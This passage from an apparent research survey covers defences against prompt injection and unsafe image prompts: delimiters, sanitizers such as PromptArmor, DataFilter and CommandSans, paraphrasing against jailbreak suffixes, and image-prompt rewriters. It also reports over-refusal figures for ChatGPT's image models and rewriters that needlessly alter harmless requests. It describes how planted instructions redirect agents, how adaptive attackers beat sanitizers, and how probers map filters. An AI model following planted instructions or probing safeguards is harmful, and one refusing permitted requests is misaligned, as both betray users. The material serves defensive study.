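Testing can't provide the missing guarantee either. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) argued that no number of automated tests can rule out a phrasing that nobody anticipated, and that testing has to start again with every new version of a model. Willison also considered 99% protection inadequate, because someone would eventually find the other 1%. How much that matters depends on what the model can do. It would be a serious weakness in an assistant that can send a user's private email to strangers, and a smaller one in a drawing app with no access to private data.

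### The rewriter has to read what it cleans

Unlike an HTML sanitizer, a prompt rewriter receives its rules and the user's request in one sequence, so the request can affect how the model applies the rules. The published DALL·E 3 rules told ChatGPT to replace names even against the user's wishes, but that instruction was also just text for the model to weigh against the request.

The rewriter also can't just ignore instructions, because a request for a picture consists of them. Suppose a user writes, "Paint my dog as a Dutch admiral, leave out the background and don't add any people." A good rewriter should keep all of these instructions. If the user adds that the admiral must look like a particular living politician, that is also an instruction about the picture, but the provider doesn't allow it. The rewriter has to separate permitted instructions from forbidden ones by their meaning, and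 even a perfect equivalent of a prepared statement would leave that decision to the model.

Such a separation would help with text from third parties. If a travel agency asks for a poster based on a hotel's web page, the model should take facts about the hotel from the page but not follow any instructions on it. The model still has to read the page in the same sequence as the agency's request. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person would, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model reading the hotel's page would have no access to the agency's customer records.

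By the same rule, it would be safer for later stages to treat a rewritten prompt as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text that went into it. The prompt will be tidy and in the service's usual style even if an instruction in the request has changed its content. A developer may also be tempted to check it less strictly because the service has already cleaned it.

It is also risky to have the rewriter approve its own output, for example by filling in a field for whether the new prompt follows the rules. Text that causes the model to write a forbidden prompt may well cause it to approve the prompt too. Suppose the rewriter produces a forbidden prompt for 2% of some set of requests, and the approval field misses 5% of forbidden prompts. If the two errors were independent, forbidden prompts would get through for only 0.1% of requests, but in the worst case they would get through for the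 full 2%.

### Marked data, fixed formats and separate checks

The simplest defence is to mark the outside text, for example by putting it between special symbols and telling the model to ignore any instructions that appear there. Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email or banking software) carries out 97 office, banking and travel tasks. Some of the messages and records the agent reads contain planted instructions, and an attack succeeds if the agent follows them.

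Delimiters alone achieved little. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that delimiters reduced attack success from 54.5% to 51.5%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested a different agent model, reported a drop from 42.5% to 30.9% against the most effective of four attacks. Repeating the user's request after the outside text worked better in both studies, reducing attack success to 29.9% and 18.9% respectively, but many attacks still succeeded.

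Microsoft's own research on marking data had more encouraging results. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success rates fell from over 50% to under 2%. The method may explain part of the gap, since Microsoft's technique has variants that mark the data more thoroughly than delimiters do. David C accepts that marking makes injection harder, but points out that the model doesn't inherently make the distinction that marking adds to the text.

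A fixed output format limits what a misled model can produce. If the model can only return a list of passages to delete, and ordinary code does the deleting, every word of the result comes from the original. A hidden instruction could still make the model delete too much or too little, but it could not make the model insert new text, such as an attacker's web address. A few lines of code can confirm that nothing has been added.

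A prompt rewriter can't work entirely this way because it also has to add detail. A provider could split the work, with one model deleting forbidden passages and another expanding what remains, so that the expanding model never sees the deleted text. This needs a second model call, which adds the kind of delay that OpenAI decided against for DALL·E 3. The form-filling design suggested for a children's drawing app is a stricter version of the same idea. But a fixed format controls only the structure of the output, so a text field in a valid form can still describe a forbidden picture.

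The third design is a separate check of the rewriter's output. The checker shouldn't share the rewriter's weakness, but another general-purpose language model may well share it. In September 2022, Willison published a post titled *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. He had already given an example in which the inspected text caused a detection model to report no attack.

David C therefore puts more weight on safeguards that don't use a language model. For an image service, simple code could compare the web addresses and phone numbers in the rewritten prompt with those in the user's own message. This would reveal any address that came only from a third-party page, such as the stranger's link on a birthday invitation. Such code can't judge whether a scene is violent, so the service would still need a trained classifier for that. David C also recommends logging all of the model's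 inputs and outputs, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can expose them.

### Paraphrasing in front of chatbots, 2023

Rewriting as a defence for text models goes back at least to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Other researchers had found that an automated search could produce a string of near-gibberish that stopped a chatbot from refusing a harmful request when added to it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each request before the chatbot received it. They expected the paraphrase to keep the request's meaning but lose the exact characters the attack depended on.

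The table gives the share of harmful requests that three small open models answered.

| Model | With the added string | With the string, after paraphrasing | Without the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but the request stayed just as harmful. Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request anyway, therefore gained very little. Its small improvement came from cases where GPT-3.5 refused to paraphrase, so Alpaca received an apology instead of the request. An image-prompt rewriter that only rewords has the same limit. It can disrupt a prompt that relies on a particular spelling or phrase, but a clear request for a forbidden picture will remain one unless the rewriter also changes its meaning.

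Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase harmless requests before other models answered them. This lowered answer quality on a standard test by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. In rare cases, GPT-3.5 answered the request instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that these cases explained part of the drop. Even without an attacker, the rewriting model sometimes took an ordinary request as an instruction to itself.

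Jain and colleagues thought paraphrasing would be most practical for requests that a detector had already flagged. Their detector looked for improbable text and caught essentially all of the gibberish strings, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary requests. If a service paraphrased only flagged requests, and paraphrasing reduced quality by 10%, the average loss across ordinary requests would be about 0.9% instead of 10%. But such a detector would miss an attack written in normal sentences. The models tested are also long obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

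### Removing instructions before an agent reads them

By 2025, researchers were building sanitizers for the documents, web pages and messages that agents read. Their task is narrower than a prompt rewriter's. They treat the user as trusted and try to remove only the instructions planted in other people's text.

Shi and colleagues' PromptArmor uses a language model with no special training to detect injected instructions in a text and copy them out. Ordinary code then finds the matching words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the detector, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to zero. The share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack rose from 64.3% to 72.0%, because it could continue the user's work after the deletion.

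This defence's success is surprising because GPT-4.1 followed so many of the same instructions when it was the agent. The model apparently detects injections much more reliably when that is its only task. The defence also depends on a capable model. When GPT-3.5 did the detection, 6.8% of attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed fewer tasks under attack than with no defence. GPT-3.5 also missed 60% of injections until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions.

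DataFilter is a language model with 8 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues trained to remove instructions inserted into data. They took about 19,000 examples, each with an instruction and some data, and inserted an instruction from another example into the data. The model learned to reproduce the data without the insertion and to leave clean data unchanged. Because it writes the text out again, it can also add words, and early versions sometimes invented an ending after deleting something. Wang and colleagues fixed this by training on texts that stop abruptly. When a tool returns structured data, their software filters each field separately and then reassembles the structure, so a mistake in one field can't break the format.

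DataFilter also takes the user's task as input. A version without the task stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. Such a filter would leave one of the benchmark's emails, a to-do list, nearly empty. With the task as context, the filter can keep those lines when the user asks for a summary of the week's to-do list.

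CommandSans, from Das and colleagues, uses a much smaller model, with 279 million parameters, to mark the tokens that belong to instructions to an AI system. Software then deletes those tokens. A request to a human reader, such as one to post a form by Friday, is supposed to stay. The model can't write text or follow instructions, so an attacker can try to make it mislabel tokens but can't give it a new task. Das and colleagues trained one version only on harmless examples and another with added examples of injections.

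| Sanitizer | Agent's model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed with no attack (of 97), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% → 0.0% | Measured only under attack |
| PromptArmor, rerun by Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 42.5% → 2.5% | 79 → 70 |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 42.5% → 1.2% | 79 → 77 |
| CommandSans, with injection examples | GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 67 → 75 |
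| CommandSans, with injection examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% → 0.7% | 86 → 82 |
| CommandSans, with injection examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 0.8% | 77 → 72 |

The task counts are converted from published percentages. The attack figures are not directly comparable between papers because Shi and colleagues counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks worked, the figures from Wang and colleagues are for whichever of four attacks did best, and Das and colleagues used a single attack.

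All three sanitizers stopped most of the attacks in these tests. Their effect on useful work is harder to judge. GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with CommandSans when there was nothing to remove. CommandSans is very unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of several tasks may be chance, including the losses of four and five tasks with the other two models. PromptArmor's loss of nine tasks is larger, and Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes removed harmless content. But they had to reconstruct PromptArmor because its code was not public, and they changed its instructions.

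The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the agent already is. With no defence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed only 5% of the planted instructions, so a sanitizer could prevent few attacks and might still keep the agent from doing some useful work. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so a developer would need to repeat them with a current model.

On other benchmarks, CommandSans did less well where the harmful part was not an instruction. The version trained only on harmless examples lowered the attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5% on emails, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on questions about computer code. Das and colleagues found that in the code questions it had removed the instructions correctly but left the malicious code beside them. DALL·E 3's rewriter similarly removed a statesman's name but left a description that identified him.

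*PARSE* (2026), which presents a sanitizer for professional documents, suggests that CommandSans might also delete legitimate wording in contracts and financial reports, where "shall" and "management directs" are routine. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Das and colleagues found no significant loss of useful work on their benchmarks. The *PARSE* sanitizer instead judges how much authority a sentence claims, given the profession it comes from.

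Cleaning had a clear advantage over blocking in these experiments. One detector that Das and colleagues tested stopped every attack on GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 7 of the 97 harmless tasks, down from 67, because the system halted whenever the detector flagged something. Wang and colleagues tested two other detectors, one of which reduced the number of completed harmless tasks from 79 to 69 and the other to 36.

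Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean texts. If one text in 1,000 contained an injection, it would flag five or six harmless texts for every real attack. A system that blocks flagged texts would discard those harmless texts entirely, whereas one that deletes suspected injections would remove only a passage from each.

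This advantage doesn't necessarily carry over to image prompts. Deleting a planted instruction restores the original document because the two are unrelated, but a forbidden element in an image prompt is often the main thing the user asked for, so removing it spoils the request. CommandSans would probably delete nearly all of a user's own prompt, since a prompt is an instruction to an AI system. These tools are better suited to cleaning the web pages and shared material that an image service's chat model reads before writing the final prompt, though none of these studies tested that use.

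Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can succeed far more often than the attacks in standard benchmarks do. In the strongest test that Wang and colleagues report, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor. A sanitizer is useful against common attacks, but the service still has to limit what a successful attack can do. For example, a model that reads strangers' web pages to make a poster doesn't need access to the user's private files or permission to send anything except the finished prompt.

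## Published rewriting methods for image generators and their results

Several research groups have published methods for rewriting a user's prompt to make it safer before it reaches an image generator. They worked with open generators, mostly early versions of Stable Diffusion, so they could run the same prompts with and without a rewriter. OpenAI never published that comparison for DALL·E 3's handling of public figures.

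Most of the tests use I2P, a public collection of about 4,700 prompts that people wrote for image generators and that tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing pictures. Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, and NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, usually grade the results. A picture normally counts as unsafe if either program flags it.

### Rewriting from the text alone

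The simplest method is to tell a general language model to make every prompt safe. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this as a stripped-down version of their own system, VALOR, on 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places, such as memorials and temples. The simple version treated every prompt as a violation, including the harmless ones, so it missed no violations.

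In 2024, Wu, Gao and colleagues trained a model specifically to rewrite prompts, which they called a universal prompt optimizer. According to Jeon and colleagues, the model first learned from pairs of prompts, one toxic and one cleaned up. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when the resulting pictures looked safe and matched the text. When Jeon and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 49% to 24%. Once trained, however, the model works from the text alone, and it edits far too much. When Lee and colleagues gave it 3,000 ordinary photo captions, it changed 74% of them.

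*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) describes PromptSan, which changes the prompt's embeddings rather than its wording. PromptSan has two variants.

The first variant, PromptSan-Modify, edits the embeddings of individual words (the numbers that represent each word). A small classifier estimates from the embeddings whether the prompt is harmful, and harmless prompts pass through unchanged. For a harmful prompt, the software calculates how strongly each word's embedding affects the classifier's output. It then adjusts the embeddings of the most influential tenth of the words, in ten small steps, towards values that the classifier rates as safe.

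The second variant, PromptSan-Suffix, keeps the user's words unchanged and appends 20 artificial ones, which are also lists of numbers. Xie and colleagues trained these suffixes in advance. An image classifier identified which of the 20 positions mattered most for the picture, and the text classifier guided the changes to those positions. Each kind of content, such as nudity or violence, has its own suffix, and the system adds one only when the text classifier flags a prompt.

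NudeNet found 659 exposed body parts in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the I2P prompts without PromptSan. It found 43 when PromptSan edited words in the prompts and 38 when it added a suffix. Armpits, bellies and feet made up 295 of the original 659. Because the totals count body parts rather than unsafe pictures, one picture of a swimmer could add several.

Editing more of the prompt made the results worse. When PromptSan-Modify changed half of the words instead of a tenth, the count of body parts rose from 43 to 92. Xie and colleagues suggest that most of these prompts contain only a few problematic words. Combining the two variants didn't help either. Editing the words and then adding the suffix left 47 body parts, and adding the suffix first left 201. The suffix apparently made the classifier rate the prompt as safer, so the words were not corrected. A provider that chains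 two text safeguards therefore has to test them in the order they will run.

PromptSan does not produce readable text, so a provider could not show a user the revised prompt. A company that rents a generator from someone else also cannot use the method, because it needs access to the generator's text encoder.

### Looking at the picture

Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR), which Jeon and colleagues published in September 2025, first generates a picture from the user's own prompt. A vision-language model then compares the picture with the request and either accepts the picture or writes a new prompt for the generator to try. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, at most three in the published tests. If the model hasn't accepted a picture by then, the user gets the last one.

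To train the model, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look at prompts and their pictures and decide whether to keep or revise each prompt. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

reward = (1 − Q16's unsafe score) + *β* × (match between the picture and the original prompt)

where *β* sets how much the match counts. The model earned the improvement in this reward from one picture to the next, plus a bonus of 0.3 for accepting a picture. The bonus should stop it from making small, pointless revisions. But when Jeon and colleagues raised it to 0.5, the unsafe rate after three rounds rose from 13% to 29%, presumably because the model accepted too many bad pictures.

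The main test used 300 prompts from I2P and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe rate fell from 49% to 18% after one round and 13% after three. Over the same rounds, a score for how well the picture matched the original request fell from 0.233 to 0.212.

Jeon and colleagues designed IPR to avoid needless edits, but their main model, with 3 billion parameters, still made many. It accepted only 7.9% of the first pictures, although the detectors passed about 51%. It therefore revised at least about 43% of all requests even though their pictures had already passed. After three rounds it had accepted only 14.8%, so most users would have received the last picture generated. A model with 7 billion parameters accepted 36.8% of the first pictures and 89.0% within three rounds. It ended with a slightly higher unsafe rate (16%) and a better match (0.239).

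IPR's results also depend on which classifier grades the pictures. Q16 supplied part of both the training reward and the final grade, which favours IPR. Jeon and colleagues repeated the test with a classifier that was not used in training. It rated 25% of the pictures unsafe without rewriting, 13% with the older universal prompt optimizer, and 11% with three rounds of IPR. IPR's lead over the optimizer was two percentage points in this test, compared with 11 under the original grading.

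Zhao and colleagues' VALOR, from November 2025, puts more work into deciding whether to rewrite. It looks for four kinds of trouble:

- words on a list of more than 150 blocked terms;
- phrases whose meaning is close to known unsafe phrases;
- a sensitive place combined with unsuitable behaviour, such as a drinking party at a war memorial;
- a prohibition that the generator might ignore, since a prompt for a notice against drug use can produce a picture of drug use.

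The rewriter's instructions depend on the kind of problem. For the memorial, they recommend another setting or more respectful behaviour. For the notice, they call for a sign with a prohibition symbol instead of the forbidden activity. The new prompt replaces the user's only if it passes another safety check. A separate checker then inspects the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a request for a respectful illustration style and generates a second one. It checks the second picture and logs the result, but returns the picture even if it fails.

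The word list is crude and includes "baby", "knife" and "recipes", so a prompt for a greeting card for a new baby would trigger a rewrite. With a language model of 1.8 billion parameters, the system missed up to a third of the violations in one test, while larger models generally missed fewer than a tenth.

On the sexual prompts in I2P, Zhao and colleagues report that VALOR cut the share of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 32.1% to 7.3%. Another table in the same paper gives VALOR's figure as zero, although the two tables match on the other methods they share. The results for sensitive places are also hard to use, because the safety check supplied with Stable Diffusion probably can't recognize disrespect at a memorial and so can't measure how well VALOR prevents it. About 63% of those prompts described violations, yet at least 84.9% of the pictures generated without any defence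 passed the check.

### Searching for the nearest safe request

SPOT, which Lee and colleagues published in February 2026, treats rewriting as a search. A language model proposes 16 small edits to the prompt and also estimates how risky each version is. To get that estimate, the software asks the model to choose between two labels, safe and unsafe, and uses the probability of "unsafe" as a share of the two. Each candidate *c*′ then gets a cost relative to the original prompt *c*:

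cost(*c*′) = distance(*c*, *c*′) + 20 × max(0, risk(*c*′) − 0.05)

The distance is the angle between the two prompts' sentence embeddings, in radians. The candidate with the lowest score is selected, and the search repeats until the estimated risk is at most 0.05, up to three times. The formula weights safety much more heavily than closeness to the original prompt. A candidate with an estimated risk of 0.10 gets a penalty of 1, so it has to be a full radian (57 degrees) closer to the original than a safe candidate to be selected.

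The generator then makes a picture from the winning prompt, and a second model, trained to judge image safety, scores it on the same scale. If the score is above 0.05, the whole procedure starts again. On average SPOT needed 1.78 attempts. For 3.6% of prompts it ran out of attempts and returned the last picture even though it had failed the check. A provider could refuse those requests instead.

Estimating risk from the text first saves time, because an image has to be generated before it can be checked. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average time per prompt was 0.38 seconds, compared with 1.93 seconds when the image judge scored every candidate.

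On the full I2P collection of unsafe prompts, SPOT reduced the unsafe rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 36% to 6%. On CoProV2, the set of unsafe prompts that Lee and colleagues used for tuning, the rate fell from 51% to 4%. The program that graded the results was different from the one SPOT used for checking.

SPOT also comes closer to canonicalization than most rewriters, because it seldom rewords its own output. It left only 7.7% of unsafe prompts unchanged on the first pass, but 77.9% of its own rewrites on the second and 90.6% on the third. This stability makes its behaviour easier to test and reproduce.

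The definition of "safe" is much stricter than any commercial provider's rules. The language model's instructions require a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" suitable for very young children, which overrides the mood of the original prompt. The image judge must reject any picture that is not clearly safe for toddlers. In a check of 1,000 unsafe CoProV2 prompts, the judge would have accepted only 4.4% of the unprotected generator's pictures, although the usual detectors flag only about half of such pictures.

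One example in the paper shows this drawback. The original prompt describes xenophobic graffiti on a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues gave SPOT several disguised versions of it, and most of the rewrites asked for a mural, including a vibrant one celebrating diversity and unity. A teacher who needed a picture of the graffiti for a lesson on racism would have received the opposite.

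### How far the pictures have to move

The bound *u* ≥ *u*₀ − TV on the chance of a violating picture is the simplest case of a theorem by Lee and colleagues. Under the theorem, a system can't lower its average unsafety score by more than the total variation distance between its old and new outputs. This holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture is violent.

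The proof takes a few lines. Choose any level *t* between 0 and 1, and consider all the pictures that score at least *t*. By definition, the old and new systems' probabilities of making a picture in this set differ by at most TV. The average score equals the average of these probabilities over all levels *t*, so the two average scores can't differ by more than TV either. Averaging over everyone's requests then gives

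average unsafety after + average TV ≥ average unsafety before

The theorem assumes only that unsafety is the average of a score with fixed limits and that the comparison is with a fixed original generator, so it holds for rewriting, refusing, retraining or any other safety measure. On CoProV2, for instance, SPOT lowered the unsafe rate from 51% to 4%, so at least 47% of the probability, averaged over the prompts, must have moved to different pictures.

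TV measures how much the output changes, not how much of the user's intent is lost, so the theorem doesn't by itself establish the tradeoff between safety and prompt alignment that Lee and colleagues describe. If someone asks for a woman reading on a beach and the generator draws her nude 40% of the time, replacing all the nude pictures with clothed ones moves 40% of the probability but serves the request better. Safety and intent preservation conflict only when the user wanted forbidden content or the rewriter removes more than it has to. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a poor rewriter can move far more probability than necessary or move it towards unsafe pictures.

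A second theorem describes an ideal version of SPOT. If it replaces every risky prompt with one whose risk with the original generator is at most *τ*, the average risk is at most *τ*, which follows almost directly from the definition. The proof that a nearest safe prompt exists assumes, among other things, that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in the pictures. With real generators, small changes to a prompt can change the pictures a lot, as OpenAI's one-word additions to DALL·E 3 prompts showed. The real SPOT also can't calculate a prompt's true risk. It checks one picture, which gives some information about that picture but little about what the same prompt would produce next time. For a user who receives only the checked picture, information about that picture is more useful than information about the prompt's other possible results.

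Loss of intent is hard to measure. Most of the papers use an automatic score for how well an image matches a text. If the text is the user's original prompt, the score falls whenever a rewriter removes forbidden content, even if it preserves everything else. Part of IPR's drop from 0.233 to 0.212 may therefore be due to the intended removal of such content. If the text is the rewritten prompt, the score doesn't measure whether the user's intent was preserved. VALOR's score on sexual prompts rose from 26.70 to 27.69. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which version of the prompt they used, but a rise is easier to explain if it was the rewritten one.

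A more direct test is to ask people whether everything permissible in the request survived. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Safety Tax* when selecting training pictures for SafePatch, a module that corrects the generation process instead of the prompt. Reviewers kept a picture only if it removed the harmful element completely and preserved the rest of the scene and its style. No one has published results from a test like this for any of the four newer rewriting methods.

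### Comparing the results

The table gives each method's main published result.

| Method | Generator and unsafe prompts | Unsafe pictures, before and after | Measured match between picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prompt optimizer, rerun by Jeon and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 300 from I2P | 49% → 24% | 0.230 after rewriting |
| PromptSan | Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | 659 → 43 or 38 detected body parts | 30.70 on harmless captions; five other methods scored 29.41 to 31.29 |
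| IPR, three rounds | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 300 from I2P | 49% → 13% | 0.212, down from 0.233 after one round |
| VALOR | Stable Diffusion 1.4, sexual prompts from I2P | 32.1% → 7.3% | 26.70 → 27.69; no change on harmless captions (24.65) |
| SPOT | Stable Diffusion 1.5, I2P | 36% → 6% | 33.42 → 33.36 on harmless captions; not measured on rewritten prompts |

The rows are not directly comparable. Every test draws on I2P, but the researchers used different parts of the collection and different detectors. VALOR's figures come from Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and PromptSan's are not rates. The match scores in the first and third rows are on a different scale from the others.

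The share of unsafe pictures without any defence also varies between papers, for reasons that are harder to identify. Like Jeon and colleagues, Meng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P with Q16 and NudeNet, but they found 27% of the pictures unsafe, compared with 49% on Jeon and colleagues' 300 prompts. SafePatch reduced Meng and colleagues' rate to 7%, and IPR reduced Jeon and colleagues' rate to 13%. Comparing only these final rates would make SafePatch look nearly twice as safe, although each method removed about 74% of the unsafe pictures.

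Lee and colleagues ran four of the rewriting methods under the same conditions, with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The harmless prompts were 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Method | Unsafe pictures from I2P | Harmless prompts left unchanged | Match on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 36% | 100% | 33.42 |
| Universal prompt optimizer | 15% | 25.9% | 28.49 |
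| IPR | 8% | 54.9% | 30.10 |
| VALOR | 18% | 92.4% | 33.28 |
| SPOT | 6% | 97.7% | 33.36 |

Methods that left more harmless prompts unchanged had higher match scores on those prompts. If unchanged prompts lost nothing, each prompt that the universal optimizer or IPR rewrote lost about seven points, a large drop from 33. So leaving harmless prompts alone preserved intent best in this test. Among the older methods, leaving more of them alone went with weaker safety. VALOR left nearly all the harmless prompts unchanged but let through more than twice as many unsafe pictures as IPR.

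SPOT did best in every column, but the harmless prompts suited it unusually well. The image judge's instructions describe a safe picture as one fit for a children's book or a "COCO-style dataset", and the harmless prompts came from COCO. A fairer test would include harmless requests that are dark or sad, such as a funeral, a boxing match or the cover of a crime novel. SPOT would probably change many of these, because it is instructed to make every scene cheerful. SPOT also had an advantage because Lee and colleagues developed it, and developers tend to know best how to configure their own method. They had to set up the other three methods from other people's work.

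All these generators are several years old, and current commercial services use rewriters alongside other checks. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about how a current service would perform, though the methods' relative strengths and weaknesses may carry over.

### Cleaned pictures, refusals and probing users

*Disciplined Diffusion*, from May 2026, makes a security argument for removing unsafe content instead of refusing the request. A typical filter blocks prompts that are too similar to known unsafe ones, so someone who submits many variations can gradually work out the filter's limit by seeing which are blocked. A service that always returns a picture, with only the offending region edited out, doesn't reveal whether a prompt crossed the limit. Honest users also benefit, because a false alarm affects only part of their picture instead of blocking all of it. The method edits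 the picture, not the prompt, but the argument also applies to a rewriter that changes prompts without telling the user.

Silently removing a forbidden element slows down a prober's search considerably, because the prober can't tell whether a safeguard removed the element or the generator happened to draw something else. Suppose some wording would produce the element 20% of the time without a safeguard. If a filter always treats the same text the same way, one attempt is enough to learn whether it blocks that wording. With silent removal, the prober would need about 14 failures in a row to be 95% sure that the wording wasn't just unlucky (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04).

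An attacker learns only yes or no from a refusal, but can learn far more from a picture. *Disciplined Diffusion* notes that probing relies on feedback from generated images, and that even subtle traces of unsafe content can guide the next attempt. Attackers will also recognize the forbidden picture when they get it, whatever the service said about earlier attempts. If the service also returns the rewritten prompt, it gives up most of the secrecy about what it changed. To measure how much the remaining secrecy helps, researchers could have the same attacker work against refusals in one trial and cleaned pictures in another, then count the attempts needed. The papers on PromptSan, IPR, VALOR and SPOT contain no such comparison.

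Failing to tell users about rewrites mostly harms honest users, because they far outnumber probers. If one request in 1,000 comes from a prober, a rewriter that changes 2.3% of harmless prompts, as SPOT did with photo captions, will silently alter about 23 honest requests for each probing one. At VALOR's rate of 7.6% the number is 76, and at IPR's it is about 450. Some of these edits will be trivial, but others will leave people repeatedly rewording a prompt without knowing that a rule is involved, or using a picture without noticing that it shows something else.

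A provider can't fully solve this with a notice. If the notice says that a safety rule changed a particular picture, someone probing the system learns that their prompt triggered a rule, just as they would from a refusal. A general statement that the service rewrites prompts reveals nothing about any one request, but it doesn't help a user whose picture came out wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to put a notice on every picture whose prompt the rewriter changed for any reason, including quality, because most of those notices would have nothing to do with safety.

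On balance, the argument supports returning a cleaned picture when most of the request is acceptable, but only weakly supports hiding the change. Hiding it slows people who keep testing the rules, but a provider can also slow them by limiting or suspending their accounts. For honest users, there is no substitute for being told about the change. When the forbidden element is the whole point of the request, a refusal is also more useful than a harmless picture of something else.

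### Opponents who know the defence

None of these methods has published results against an attacker who knew how it worked and adapted to it. Xie and colleagues tested PromptSan only on existing collections of prompts. Jeon and colleagues showed a few examples of IPR revising real-world attempts to get around DALL·E 3's rules, but gave no success rate.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on prompts from four published attack methods. Without a defence, between 34% and 64% of the resulting pictures passed the safety check, and with VALOR at least 99.3% did. Lee and colleagues tested SPOT against four published attacks, which raised its unsafe rate on CoProV2 from 4% to at most 6%. Neither paper describes adapting the attacks to its own defence. *Disciplined Diffusion* likewise relies on collections of adversarial prompts released by other researchers.

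Such tests are still informative because many people who try to get around a safeguard copy prompts that worked elsewhere. Paraphrasing experiments on chatbots suggest that a rewriter is well suited to stopping these copied prompts. The results don't show how well a rewriter handles prompts tailored to it. It could do much worse against them, as the sanitizers that protect AI agents did against tailored attacks.

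SPOT would be a good candidate for an adapted test because its models are publicly available and its instructions are in the paper. An evaluator could run the complete system, including the retries and the image judge, and let the attacker learn from the results. The image judge would probably matter more than the rewriter, because a prompt that misleads the rewriter still has to produce a picture that the judge accepts, unless the system runs out of attempts and returns a rejected picture.

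## ChatGPT's image models, 2025 and 2026: what rewriting adds to other checks

OpenAI's system cards for the image models that followed DALL·E 3 contain enough numbers for a rough comparison of ChatGPT with and without rewriting, though nobody outside the company can test this directly by running the same prompts both ways. The most useful is the April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which gives separate counts for a standard mode, which tends to draw what the user asks for, and a thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones.

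### Rewriting leaves the list of safeguards

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, which replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, and listed its main safeguards. The chat model can refuse to call the image tool. If it calls the tool, text and image classifiers can block the prompt before generation. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies then check the finished picture and can block it. The list does not include rewriting, which was one of the five safeguards around DALL·E 3.

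The chat model may well have kept rewriting prompts, since OpenAI's current developer documentation still describes this. But it no longer did most of the safety work that DALL·E 3's rewriter had done. That rewriter had to remove the names of public figures, whereas the new service allowed pictures of adult public figures within its other rules and let people opt out of being depicted. The new service also refused requests for the style of a living artist instead of having the chat model reword them. OpenAI planned to vary the people in its pictures by adding more diverse examples to the model's training.

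The new generator could also edit uploaded photographs, and a text rewriter can do little to prevent harmful edits when the harm depends on who is in the photograph. "Put these two people in the same room" is harmless if they are old friends, but it is a way to fake evidence if they are a minister and a gangster. OpenAI therefore needed to check the images too. At launch, for example, it did not allow edits to realistic photos of children, and it built a classifier to detect such photos. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognized 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

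### What refusals cost

In conversations from human red teamers, the 4o chat model's refusals prevented some unsafe pictures but caused many more over-refusals. OpenAI ran the same comparison on two other sets of prompts. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates.

| Source of the test prompts | Unsafe results, without and with refusals | Over-refusals, without and with refusals |
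|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

If both rates are shares of the same conversations, refusals blocked about five permitted requests for every unsafe result they prevented in the first set, and about eleven in the second. Refusals made little difference to either rate with the real-world prompts. OpenAI meant that set to reflect production use but drew its examples from across the safety categories, so 7.1% is presumably far above the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules.

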